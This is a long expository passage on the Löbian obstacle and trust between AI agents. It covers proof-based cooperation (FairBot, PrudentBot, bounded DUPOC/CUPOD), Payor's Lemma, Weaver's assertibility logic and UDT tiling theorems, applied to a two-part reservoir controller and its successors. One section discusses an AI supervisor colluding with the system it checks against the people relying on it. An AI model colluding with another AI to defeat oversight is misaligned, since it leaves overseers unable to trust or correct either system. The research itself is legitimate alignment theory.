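If the plan is worse than the default, a finite calculation with some M and N will show it. The claim that the plan is at least as good as the default is therefore equivalent to the claim that a search for such an M and N never halts, provided that the rewards, discounts and sum of the discounts are computable rational numbers. An agent on Fallenstein's chain can then approve successors indefinitely. Discounting also removes the reason to procrastinate. If there is a reward for every day after somebody clears the drain, each day of waiting loses some reward, and a sound theory will not prove that waiting is as good as acting now.

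Squark accepted that the black-box version was open to the paradox and proposed a similar restriction, to goals whose failure always shows up after finitely many steps. In Squark's example, an agent has to output m² + 1 at each step m, or output 0 at the first step where it deviates. Squark did not consider the paradox a severe problem, because avoiding it only requires a kind of continuity in the utility function.

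Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the paradox. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* uses an oracle that answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle themselves. Each agent must press a button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will. At every step, the oracle has to give probability 1 that the current agent or a later one presses. If it gave less, the probability for later agents alone would also be below 1, so the current agent would have to press, which would make the probability 1. But once every probability is 1, no agent has to press, and it is consistent that none ever does.

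The post reports Fallenstein's suggestion that actions far enough in the future should have little effect on utility. In a reply, someone questioned whether this fits what people value, since it would make a wonderful civilisation that lasts for some fixed time and then dies almost as good as one that lasts forever. One commenter said the paradox matters because a person sees at once that the button will be pressed only if somebody presses it now, so a theory that leaves this out has not captured how people reason. Later, somebody still found the paradox hard to take seriously because infinite situations seem so unlikely.

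Fallenstein and Soares regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem. They could not extend their method to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program designed to rewrite itself once it proves that rewriting is better than continuing unchanged. Such a machine cannot prove its own theory consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might later accept any plan, including, by luck, the best one. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing unchanged.

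## Agreement on a single statement, where the same loop succeeds

When two reasoners certify each other, the circular argument between them proves any sentence they trust each other about, whether or not it is true. The same argument is useful when the reasoners make the sentence true by acting on a proof of it. The standard example comes from game theory.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Each player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0.

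The best move can change if the players are programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot. Any change to its code ends the cooperation, which is also the weakness of the copier in the chocolate problem. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

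### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. We again assume that an oracle reports what PA proves. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection looks as stable as mutual cooperation because each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does. Let A and B be FairBots that two programmers wrote independently, and let a and b be the statements that A cooperates with B and that B cooperates with A, respectively. PA proves a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a from the source code.

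1. □(a and b) → (□a and □b), since a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
2. (□a and □b) → (a and b), from the two programs.
3. □(a and b) → (a and b), from lines 1 and 2.
4. a and b, by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves that both cooperate, and because it does, they do.

Line 3 has the same form as a certificate, □x → x, but a different source. In the two-part agent, A's certificate covered sentences such as "opening this gate is safe", whose truth depends on the water and the valley. A proof would not change either of them. The FairBots need □x → x only for the sentence "both cooperate", and they get it by reading two programs. A proof of that sentence would cause both programs to cooperate, which would make it true even if some of PA's other theorems were false.

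The halves of a reservoir controller could use this rule to act together. Suppose A runs an upper gate and B a lower one, and opening only one of them would flood a pumping station. If each half opens its gate when it proves that the other will open its own, both gates open, and neither half has to certify the other's theory.

FairBot has a weakness as a player, because it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so passes up an extra point. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates if two conditions hold:

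- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA plus Con(PA) proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against the program that always cooperates. Its second condition needs the stronger theory because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA can disprove that DefectBot cooperates, so saying that PA has no such proof amounts to Con(PA), which PA cannot prove. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would no longer cooperate with itself. FairBots can cooperate with each other without a proof that PA is consistent, but PrudentBot also needs a proof that PA does not prove a certain statement.

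### FairBots with different theories

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different theories. Barasz and colleagues require only that the two theories share a base theory that obeys Löb's theorem. Both theories must prove everything the base proves, and the base must be able to prove that they do. PA is such a base for S and T. Let A now cooperate if S proves b, and let B cooperate if T proves a.

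1. If PA proves "a and b", then S proves b and T proves a, since both theories contain PA.
2. A and B then both cooperate, by their programs.
3. PA can carry out lines 1 and 2, so by Löb's theorem it proves "a and b".

The two theories can even contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues give the example of PA plus Con(PA) and PA plus "PA is inconsistent". The disagreement does not matter because the whole proof takes place in PA.

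Two FairBots can agree to cooperate even if neither one's theory is sound, but a FairBot needs a sound theory to be safe from exploitation by other opponents. For example, if B has "PA is inconsistent" as an axiom, it would cooperate with a program that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent. Because PA is consistent, that program defects.

### Proof searches with a limit

No real program can search through infinitely many proofs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, therefore proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. In the simplified form that Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, use, it concerns a statement p(k) about a number k:

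Suppose the theory proves, for all large k, "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)". If f(k) grows faster than the logarithm of k, the theory proves p(k) for all large k.

Their bounded FairBot, DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", checks every possible proof of up to k characters. Let p(k) be the statement that two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate, and let f(k) be k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both copies find it and cooperate. The theorem then gives a proof of p(k) for all large k. That proof is a fixed argument with the number k written into it, so for large k it fits within the limit.

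Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who had around five minutes to discuss it. About 95% guessed the opposite, that the search would run out and the programs would defect. A common reason was that DUPOC would have to prove that it proves that it proves, and so on forever. Löb's argument avoids this regress by using one sentence that refers to itself.

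CUPOD is DUPOC with cooperation and defection exchanged. It cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two copies of CUPOD with a large limit defect against each other, even though CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates with it. The proof is the same as for DUPOC, with the two actions exchanged. The outcome of the loop depends on which action a program takes when it finds a proof.

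Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could use similar reasoning. Two organisations might inspect each other's rules, staff and culture, and find that each will cooperate once it knows the other will. They then sign a document predicting that both will cooperate. The document doesn't enforce anything, but members of both can read it and conclude that the other organisation will cooperate. Critch and colleagues also warn that organisations that act like CUPOD could start to defect once they understand each other well enough. The theorems cover only programs that check formal proofs, so applying them to organisations is an analogy.

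### What a limited search can establish

DUPOC and CUPOD are mirror images. Critch and colleagues conjectured that when the two meet, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they could not prove it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved it for PA extended with two symbols for the actions and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another proof of the same length, so a program and its mirror image always take opposite actions against each other. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

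They also checked their results in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program verifies every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but this does not make the proofs less reliable, because Lean checks them all the same. A reader still has to trust an existing logic library and ten definitions that the authors added.

Duclaux and colleagues also report that Löb's theorem refutes one of the answers in the 2022 paper. A program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" will defect even against an opponent that always cooperates, whereas the paper said it would cooperate. If there is a short proof that the program defects, then "I cooperate" is provably false, which makes the whole implication provable, so the program defects. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists.

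Other matches depend on whether a program can prove that a search has failed. One example is a program that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC its search fails, so it cooperates. DUPOC cooperates in return only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the other program's search, also of up to k characters, finds nothing. Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof this short would also yield a proof, of about k characters, that the system has no contradiction up to about that length. Nobody knows whether such a short consistency proof exists. PrudentBot could use a stronger theory to prove that a search fails, but a program with a limited search can only raise the limit.

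AI developers may use one AI system to criticise or supervise another, and the check fails if the two cooperate against the people relying on it. Duclaux and colleagues therefore studied programs that have only partial information about each other. They prove that if each player can change what its program does without the other program detecting it, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both defect. In experiments with eight programs, more information generally led to more cooperation, except in some narrow ranges where the programs had little information about each other. This is weak evidence about real AI systems, since it comes from eight programs playing one game. But the two-part agent is close to the extreme of full information, because its halves read each other's source code, and they are supposed to check each other.

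### Payor's Lemma

Payor found another way to prove cooperation. His lemma says:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

The sign ⊢ means that the theory proves what follows it. The proof takes four lines:

1. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x). By ordinary logic x implies "□x → x", and D1 and D2 carry this implication inside the box.
2. ⊢ □x → x, from line 1 and the assumption.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x), from line 2 by D1.
4. ⊢ x, from line 3 and the assumption.

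In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates" and □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that the group cooperates if it verifies that it will. The lemma's assumption is then that the group cooperates if it verifies that it is trustworthy, and its conclusion is that the group cooperates.

In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Critch applies the lemma to three agents with different theories. Each cooperates if its own theory proves that the group is trustworthy in this sense. The lemma shows that all three cooperate. This proof takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that starts from Löb's theorem.

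For agents that rely on ordinary proofs, the lemma gives a shorter argument but no new results. By Löb's theorem, in the form PA proves about itself, □(□x → x) implies □x, and line 1 is the converse. The two formulas are therefore equivalent, so Payor's assumption amounts to □x → x, the assumption of Löb's theorem.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) missed the same equivalence when it proposed a new FairBot based on the lemma. The new FairBot cooperates if PA proves "if it is provable that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Four months later, a follow-up by the same author acknowledged in its title that this was just the original FairBot. Suppose the new program cooperates. By D3, PA proves that it cooperates, and also proves that there is a proof of this. Combined with the implication, this proves that the opponent cooperates, which is what the original FairBot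 looks for.

The lemma could matter for agents that reason with probabilities. Let □x now mean "I give x a probability above 90%". An engineer who gives a dam failure a probability of 1% can be sure that "if I give failure more than 90%, it will happen" is true, because its first half is false. If Löb's theorem held for this kind of belief, the engineer would have to expect the dam to fail. Abram Demski, a researcher formerly at MIRI, points out that because the theorem fails here, agents that reason this way avoid the Löbian obstacle but also lose the argument that makes FairBots cooperate.

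Unlike Löb's proof, Payor's does not use D3 or a self-referring sentence. It uses D2 only to go from a theorem "x implies y" to "confidence in x implies confidence in y". Probabilities satisfy this rule, since y is then at least as likely as x, but they do not satisfy D2 in general. For example, someone who gives 95% to P and 95% to "if P, then Q" may give Q only 90%.

In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), Demski adds that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile. If an agent is confident that two theories are sound, it shouldn't matter much which one it uses, yet a small difference in strength can decide whether the agents cooperate. For example, PrudentBot stops cooperating with itself if it uses PA for both of its conditions. Demski hopes that a method based on Payor's Lemma would avoid this fragility.

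So far this is mostly a hope. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023), Demski proved a version of the lemma from two axioms about probability, but had not checked that the axioms could be added consistently, and called the result very limited evidence for a wider conjecture. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor’s Lemma* (2023) claims a proof within one logic, but its author later called the post's framing somewhat confused. In 2025 Demski still had no decision procedure for the probabilistic case.

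### Joint approval of a successor

A designer might try to use FairBot's rule to approve successors. A would approve a proposed machine C if S proves that B approves C, and B would approve C if T proves that A approves C. These rules have the same form as those of two FairBots with different theories, with "approves C" in place of "cooperates", so A and B both approve C.

The argument doesn't depend on what C does, so the two halves would approve a machine that opens every gate at once as well as a careful controller. They are like two managers who each sign an expense claim because the other one will. Unlike in the collapse of the two-part agent, neither theory has to be inconsistent or prove anything false. S proves that B approves C, which is true, but their approval doesn't make C safe. A comment on *Comparing Payor & Löb* calls the general problem "harmful fatalism", in which an agent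 brings about a bad outcome because it believes the outcome will happen.

The obvious repair is to require a proof of safety as well. A approves C if S proves that B approves C and that C is safe, and B approves C if T proves that A approves C and that C is safe.

1. If A approves C, S proves that C is safe. If B approves C, T proves that C is safe.
2. Conversely, suppose S and T both prove that C is safe. PA can check both proofs.
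3. If PA also proved that both halves approve C, then S and T would prove it too. Each half would have everything it needs and would approve C.
4. PA can carry out line 3, so by Löb's theorem it proves that both halves approve C, and they do.

The two halves therefore approve C exactly when each can prove on its own that C is safe. If they use the same theory, they approve exactly what a single agent using that theory could prove safe. If their theories differ, B can block a machine that A would have accepted, which helps if S contains a mistake. But B cannot help A approve anything that A could not prove safe, and the pair still cannot approve a successor as strong as A.

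A weaker test does not help either. Suppose both halves reason in PA, and each approves C if PA proves the statement p, "if both halves approve C, then C is safe". Both approve C exactly when PA proves p, so p is equivalent to "if p is provable, then C is safe". This is the self-referring sentence L from the proof of Löb's theorem, with "C is safe" in place of P. By line 7 of that proof, if L is provable, so is P. So the halves approve C only if PA proves outright that C is safe.

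### Whether cooperation and self-modification are one problem

In *Self-modification as a game theory problem* (2017), Slepnev argued that a good theory of cooperation would also be a theory of stable self-modification. An agent that cooperates with a partner and an agent that builds a successor both need to know that another agent's actions will serve their goals, and neither can fully understand an agent as powerful and complex as itself. He concluded that neither problem can be much easier than the other.

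*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* had already matched some of its programs with strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The refuser corresponds to defecting, the copier to CliqueBot, and the prover to simulating the opponent. But applying FairBot's method directly to successors gave the conditional rule that approves every program, and the post ended with the question of what the right analogy was.

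In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players' actions determine the whole result, and everyone knows in advance that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. Once each FairBot knows that the other will cooperate, it has nothing else to find out. The analogy fails in the joint-approval example because the result also depends on what the machine does after A and B approve it, and a proof that both will approve it doesn't establish what it will do. Demski makes the related point that the strategy Critch bases on Payor's Lemma works only for a known game in which someone has already defined what counts as cooperating.

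Slepnev's step-counter fits the analogy better because safety in the chocolate problem depends partly on which programs an agent approves. Two step-counters approve each other by a loop like FairBot's, since a proof that they are equally safe would make them equally safe. But this relies on both already saying yes to chocolate. If one of them refused it, a proof about their approvals could not make them equally safe, so the test has to check their answers about chocolate separately.

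Slepnev's claim that neither problem can be much easier than the other does not hold for the simple cooperation FairBot achieves, because FairBot does not have to judge what a powerful agent will do, which is the unsolved part of self-modification. Slepnev could reply that a full theory of cooperation would have to cover games whose results the players must work out for themselves. His claim is more plausible for such games, but a theory that covers them must include a way to make that judgment.

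Commenters on Slepnev's post raised other differences. A stranger can show an agent false source code, but an agent can directly inspect a successor it builds itself. A partner may also want different things, so the two have to bargain over how to divide the gains. One defender of cooperation between AIs admitted in the discussion that almost nothing is known about how they would bargain. A theory of safe successors would not solve that problem.

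In one proposal from the same discussion, two AIs with different goals could avoid a war by agreeing on the design of a joint AI, building it where both can watch, gradually handing over their resources and then shutting down. To cooperate in this way, they would first have to solve the successor problem, because each would need to be confident that the new machine will keep to the agreement, although it may be more capable than either of them.

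## Trust that does not rest on a proof of soundness

Most mathematicians who use PA believe that its theorems are true, although PA cannot prove this. An artificial agent might hold a similar belief about its own theory without proof. The halves of a two-part agent could then rely on each other without certificates, if this belief can extend to a partner and the partner's successors.

### Belief held outside the logic

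In one LessWrong proposal, an agent believes in its logic L from outside L, without relying on a proof that L is sound. The proposer argues that any agent that acts on its own proofs must already hold such a belief. A formula is only a string of symbols until someone decides what the symbols stand for, such as gates or water levels. The claim that L is sound is about this interpretation, which lies outside L, so the proposer sees no problem if the agent cannot prove that claim.

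One objection was that L and this belief together form a new system, L′, which does not establish its own soundness. The proposer answered that it doesn't have to. If A builds B to produce proofs in L, it doesn't matter what B believes about L, or whether B believes anything. B could even work in an inconsistent extension of L, as long as every proof it gives A is a valid L-proof.

The critic saw two ways to read this answer, and thought that neither avoids the Löbian obstacle:

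- A acts on L′, but B may act only on L-proofs. B is then weaker than A, as with ranked theories.
- A and B both act only on L-proofs. A then cannot approve B, because it would need an L-proof that acting on L-proofs is safe.

The critic and the proposer also disagreed about what trust means. For the critic, A trusts B if A willingly leaves an important task to B. The proposer rejected any definition under which an agent fails to trust itself, and applied the word only to what B proves. The proposer treated making sure that B acts properly on its proofs as a separate problem. The critic later admitted to having insisted too stubbornly on one definition. But a two-part agent needs trust in the critic's sense, because its halves have to approve machines that will act.

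A designer could try to combine the two readings by requiring both halves to move gates only on L-proofs, but letting them use their outside belief when they approve a machine. Each half can then approve the other as an operator of gates. L serves as a shared referee whose soundness they believe but do not prove. However, a half that approves successors is acting on L′, and a belief in L does not cover those approvals. So A and B can trust each other to move gates but not to choose successors, and no successor can act on anything that L does not prove.

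### Assertible instead of true

The critic had also asked what would change in the agent's design. The logician Weaver had already given one answer after a MIRI workshop in December 2013. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) changes both the agent's theory and its rule for acting.

Weaver imagines a machine that may open a gate once it has proved that doing so is safe, and an assistant that proves theorems for it in the same theory. When the assistant reports a proof, the machine learns only that the claim is provable. It still has to check the proof line by line, although it already knows the check will succeed.

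A simple remedy is to let the machine also act on a proof that the claim is provable. Weaver points out that this misses two cases. The machine may prove that for each day n there is a proof that the gate is safe on day n, without being able to prove that the gate is safe on every day. Or it may prove "either the gate is safe or there is a proof that it is" without being able to prove either part.

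Weaver therefore adds a predicate to the theory, Assertible(P), which means that there is a perfect justification for asserting P. A claim about all numbers is assertible exactly when each of its instances is, and if P and P → Q are both assertible, so is Q. Another axiom, called capture, is P → Assertible(P).

The theory does not include the converse, Assertible(P) → P. That principle would guarantee the conclusion of every justification, including any that relied on the principle itself. A version of the liar paradox shows the danger. Let X be a sentence equivalent to "X is not assertible".

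1. Suppose X is true. Then X is not assertible, but by capture it is. So X is false.
2. If the theory had the axiom Assertible(X) → X, it would follow that X is not assertible.
3. This is equivalent to X, which contradicts line 1.

Without the axiom, the argument stops at line 1. For sentences that contain the new predicate, Weaver also has to give up the law that every sentence is either true or false, because with that law the theory would prove that a contradiction is assertible.

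The theory has one last axiom, which states that all its other axioms are assertible. It can then reason about its own theorems:

1. All the other axioms are assertible, by the last axiom.
2. The last axiom is assertible too, by capture.
3. Each step in a proof leads from assertible sentences to an assertible sentence.
4. So every theorem is assertible, by induction on the length of proofs.

Weaver's system verifies its own soundness in the sense that it proves, in a single statement, that all its theorems are assertible. It does not prove that they are true. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible, which does not conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem because the system cannot prove the consistency itself.

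The rule for acting makes up for the missing step by letting a proof of Assertible(P) allow any action that a proof of P would allow. The machine can now act on its assistant's report, and the rule also handles both of the harder cases. Weaver proves that if the arithmetical axioms are true, the theory never proves a false sentence of arithmetic assertible. Consistent axioms are not enough, because a machine that starts from PA plus "PA is inconsistent" can prove that 0 = 1 is assertible, and from there that everything is. Here too, someone outside has to judge that the axioms are true.

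Weaver does not discuss machines that rely on each other, but the method extends to a pair. Give each half an axiom that the basic axioms of both halves are assertible. Each can then prove that all the other's theorems are assertible. The argument behind the collapse now runs as follows:

1. If S proves P, T proves that S proves P.
2. T therefore proves Assertible(P).
3. A relies on T's theorems, so A concludes Assertible(Assertible(P)).

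A's trust in B still leads back to A, but A never infers P itself, which it would have to do for Löb's theorem to apply. If the arithmetical axioms of both halves are true, Weaver's proof covers the two theories together, and neither half will prove that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. B's theory may be stronger than A's. A can still act on anything that it can prove B's theory proves, so the difference in strength matters little in practice.

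The partners discussed so far only report theorems. Weaver finds the problem much harder when the second machine acts on its own, because the first must approve all its future judgments at once. Each time one machine relies on another's proof, the conclusion gains a layer of "assertible". If both machines may act on conclusions with any number of layers, the first cannot determine in advance how many layers it will end up with.

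Weaver's solution gives each machine in a line of successors its own number of layers. The first may act on a proof that its goal is assertible κ₁ layers deep, the next κ₂ layers deep, and so on, with each number one less than the one before. A machine adds one layer when it relies on its successor, which makes up the difference and lets it approve the successor. All the machines use the same theory, and none is weaker than its parent.

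No ordinary whole number can go down by one forever, but the theory can contain the names κ₁, κ₂ and so on without contradiction because any single proof uses only finitely many of them. Weaver admits that this solution is nonstandard and thinks the problem, as posed, probably has no standard solution.

A can approve B, but B cannot approve A, because B's rule has one layer fewer than A's and B has no way to remove layers. The halves can still take turns, with A approving B, B approving A′ and so on, much as in the design where trust falls by one level at each handover.

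### Giving up one of Löb's conditions

Löb's theorem needs D1, D2, D3 and a self-referring sentence. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) asks which of these a logic of knowledge can do without. Such a logic has a symbol for "agent A knows that" in place of □, and usually an axiom that if A knows P, then P is true. This axiom has the form of a soundness schema. Ahrenbach shows that when combined with Löb's theorem, several standard logics of knowledge imply that the agent knows everything, including falsehoods.

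Because philosophers would not accept that someone can know something false, and people plainly can understand sentences that refer to themselves, Ahrenbach keeps D1 and D2 and gives up the counterpart of D3, "if A knows P, then A knows that it knows P". The two resulting logics also describe belief. An agent's beliefs must be consistent, and in one of the logics it cannot believe P while also believing that it doesn't know P.

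Ahrenbach's symbols are indexed by agent, but no axiom connects what one agent knows with what another knows. The agents still trust each other, because "if B knows P, then P" is an axiom and every agent knows the axioms. A therefore knows that whatever B knows is true, and B knows the same about A. This does not lead to the collapse, which also requires a step from "A knows P" to "B knows that A knows P" that the logic does not include.

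But this trust is of little use to a two-part agent. A usually learns that B *believes* a gate is safe, or that B has proved in T that it is safe, and neither shows that B knows it is safe. If "know" meant "have a proof", the condition Ahrenbach drops would still hold, because it would be D3.

There is also a more basic problem. Suppose the logic can prove that a sentence Y is equivalent to "A does not know Y".

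1. If A knew Y, then Y would be true, so A would not know Y. Therefore A does not know Y.
2. This is equivalent to Y, so the logic proves Y.
3. By D1, A knows Y, which contradicts line 1.

The argument is a form of the knower paradox and does not use D3. Ahrenbach shows that the new logics do not imply Löb's theorem, but the proof uses models that cannot contain a sentence like Y. The logics are therefore safe from Löb's theorem but not from self-reference in general. The axioms for belief, taken by themselves, escape the argument because they require beliefs to be consistent but not true, so under them A can trust only that B will not contradict itself.

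Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents with a Löb-safe logic, which cannot use the FairBots' argument, would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Estimates that trust later estimates

Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilities, as the engineer's estimate of a dam failure showed. Stuart Armstrong observed this in 2013, but *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that he did not show that agents who reason this way will tile.

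The most developed method for giving probabilities to mathematical claims is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. A logical inductor works like a market in which imaginary traders buy and sell tickets that pay one dollar if a given sentence turns out to be true. The price of a ticket is the inductor's probability for that sentence. The inductor sets its prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

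This gives an inductor a kind of trust in its later self. Its current estimate of a quantity gets ever closer to its current expectation of what it will estimate later. If it kept giving claims a probability of 60% while expecting to give them 80% a month later, a trader could get rich by buying now and selling then. The inductor does not expect its later estimates to be too high or too low in any way that it could already correct, though they may still be wrong.

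A researcher's online write-up of a tiling result for logical inductors shows how far this is from trust in a successor. At each step, the agent chooses between two actions and takes the one with the higher expected utility. It can also consider letting another algorithm choose for a fixed number of steps. Under a strong assumption about how well the agent judges situations it would not normally get into, the expected gain from handing over the choice eventually shrinks to zero or becomes negative, so the agent comes to trust its own choices over the other algorithm's.

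The write-up gives more space to the obstacles than to the result:

- The proof works only for algorithms whose actions the inductor can efficiently compute in advance. Even an algorithm that looks at its surroundings before it acts may be too hard to compute. So the result says nothing about a rival as capable as the inductor.
- The number of steps cannot grow with time. Longer stretches require more of the inductor's estimates to be accurate at once, and some of them may always be too new to have settled. The researcher compares this to swimming to an island that keeps receding. A swimmer who could reach it by never stopping may still stay on shore, for want of confidence in every later stroke.
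- An agent gets no feedback on actions it never takes, and it may never have tried rewriting its own code.
- If the later self has forgotten something that the current self knows, its opinion may no longer be a good guide.

The setting also leaves out situations where someone predicts the agent's choice, which are common when two agents can read each other's programs. An inductor's guarantee covers only its own prices, so if A and B are separate inductors, the argument about a trader who buys today and sells next month does not apply across their two markets.

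### Trust as not wanting to interfere

Demski and colleagues define trust as follows: A trusts B if A, given the chance to modify B, does not prefer to do so. This definition does not mention truth or proof. Whether A trusts B depends on which modifications are available. A might be content with B's choice of gate but still want to replace its pump.

Their results concern agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In a standard example, someone who can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask you for $10. On tails, they give you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $10. But before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average, so a UDT agent pays. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* gives the usual reason to expect such agents to tile, which is that they already honour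 every commitment they would have wanted to make and so have no need to bind or rewrite themselves.

One version of UDT chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single computation. Demski and colleagues easily prove that this version never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that only its outward behaviour affects the outcome. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that makes all its choices at once has no separate decisions to trust. Their main theorem is about Dai's original version, which makes each choice separately and may not know what it will choose in other situations.

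Suppose that an agent controls the reservoir's spillway, and in the morning it could lock the spillway open for the evening. The theorem says that it will not strictly prefer this to its best ordinary action. The proof uses five assumptions. The first, *limited self-modification*, is that such an action fixes exactly one other choice and cannot force further modifications. The other four appear in the argument:

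1. Locking the spillway is worth exactly as much as pretending to lock it and then opening it in the evening anyway (*fine-grained fairness*).
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary morning action and an evening choice.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if it takes a suitable morning action and leaves the evening choice to "whichever one belongs to the best combination" (*faith in joint argmax*).
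4. It is certain that this is also the evening choice that looks best on its own (*action coordination*).
5. It is certain that in the evening it will choose whatever looks best on its own (*knowledge of decision procedure*). So the value at line 3 is just the value of its best ordinary morning action.

Line 4 excludes cases in which choices made separately produce a poor combined result. For example, an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other turn, it will press red on this one too, and it would gain from a modification that forced it to press green both times.

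Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and criticise their own assumptions. They describe the limits on self-modification as severe. They also think line 3 requires too much, because the agent must estimate the value of its evening choice as accurately as if it already knew what that choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

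They want such theorems to apply between different agents as well. For example, a person might trust an AI system, or an AI system might trust people enough not to interfere when they shut it down. So far the theorems cover only a single agent's own choices. But they do not mention time, so the two choices could be made by A and B at the same moment instead of by one agent in the morning and the evening. The proof would then still hold if A and B had the same goals and initial probabilities, and each were certain how the other chooses.

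Under those conditions, neither half would want to override the other. Löb's theorem does not block this mutual trust, because A never infers that a claim is true from the fact that B has proved it. But if each half can modify the other, A might lock B's gate at the same moment that B locks A's, and the result would depend on which was faster. The formalism of Demski and colleagues assumes that such races do not occur.

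The conditions leave out much of what a designer would want from two halves. If A and B had different goals, B's best choice might be one that A would want to prevent. In *Coherent Care*, Demski says that UDT needs someone to supply its initial probabilities, and that this seems a lot to require when the aim is to understand trust between people and AI systems, which may not even share the same concepts. The theorem also does not cover stronger successors, because the modifications it considers change single choices and not the ability to reason. Nor do the conditions require the shared goal to be a good one, so two halves that both wanted to flood the valley would trust each other just as much as two careful ones.

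### Learning how good later choices will be

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later manuscript, tries to weaken the assumption at line 3. The agent still doesn't know what it will choose later, and now its estimate of how good those choices will be may also be wrong.

The manuscript first allows an error of at most ε at line 3 of the proof. The other lines do not enlarge it, so the agent prefers a self-modifying action by at most ε. The agent then faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from the rewards. The manuscript argues that the average error, and with it the average preference for self-modification, goes to zero. The agent may still want to modify itself in some rounds, as long as these rounds become rare or the expected gain becomes small.

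Learning alone does not guarantee this, because errors can also enter at lines 4 and 5. The manuscript gives three ways to control them. The first is to assume that the probability of each evening choice does not depend on the morning action, and that one morning action is best whatever happens in the evening. The second is to settle for the best policy within a restricted class, which may not include the best policy overall. The third drops these assumptions about the values, but requires the agent to try every combination of actions infinitely often, with decreasing frequency.

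The last option is hard to accept for a reservoir, because one of the combinations may flood the valley. The agent can test a self-modification without carrying it out, by pretending to modify itself and then making the choice the modified agent would make, but that choice is still real and could cause the flood. The average reward must also stay the same over time, and a flood would permanently change the rewards available.

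The manuscript leaves open the case that matters most for A and B, in which the successor runs its own logical inductor. Its proof relies on a single set of prices, so the agent judges both its present action and its successor's choices by the same estimates. With two inductors there are two sets of prices, and the agent needs some way to value the successor's estimates. The manuscript suggests that the agent might pass on the structure of its decision problem and a commitment to learn about it properly, instead of a prediction of what the successor will do.

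### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

A software engineer might doubt that the designer of an agent needs to worry about Löb's theorem. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, yet engineers have proved that particular compilers and operating-system kernels meet their specifications. They did this by writing programs that are easy to reason about, and perhaps the designer of an agent can do the same.

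The comparison works for a controller with a fixed table of water levels and gate positions. An engineer can check every entry, and the controller does no reasoning that the proof could depend on. The comparison also works for a fixed outer program that checks each proof before a gate moves.

A general reasoner is different because it acts on theorems that nobody has proved yet. An engineer can verify that the reasoner moves a gate only after finding a proof that the movement is safe, but cleaner code does not let the engineer infer "this is safe" from "there is a proof that this is safe". Engineers can work around undecidability by avoiding difficult programs, but a designer who wants the successor to use the parent's full theory cannot avoid Löb's theorem by choosing an easier theory, because it applies to every consistent theory that contains PA and whose axioms a program can list.

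The engineer outside the system can use a stronger theory than the reasoner's, or simply trust the reasoner's theory, as people trust Peano arithmetic. That may be enough for a machine that people inspect and replace, but it does not help a machine that must choose its own successors when no one is there to check them.

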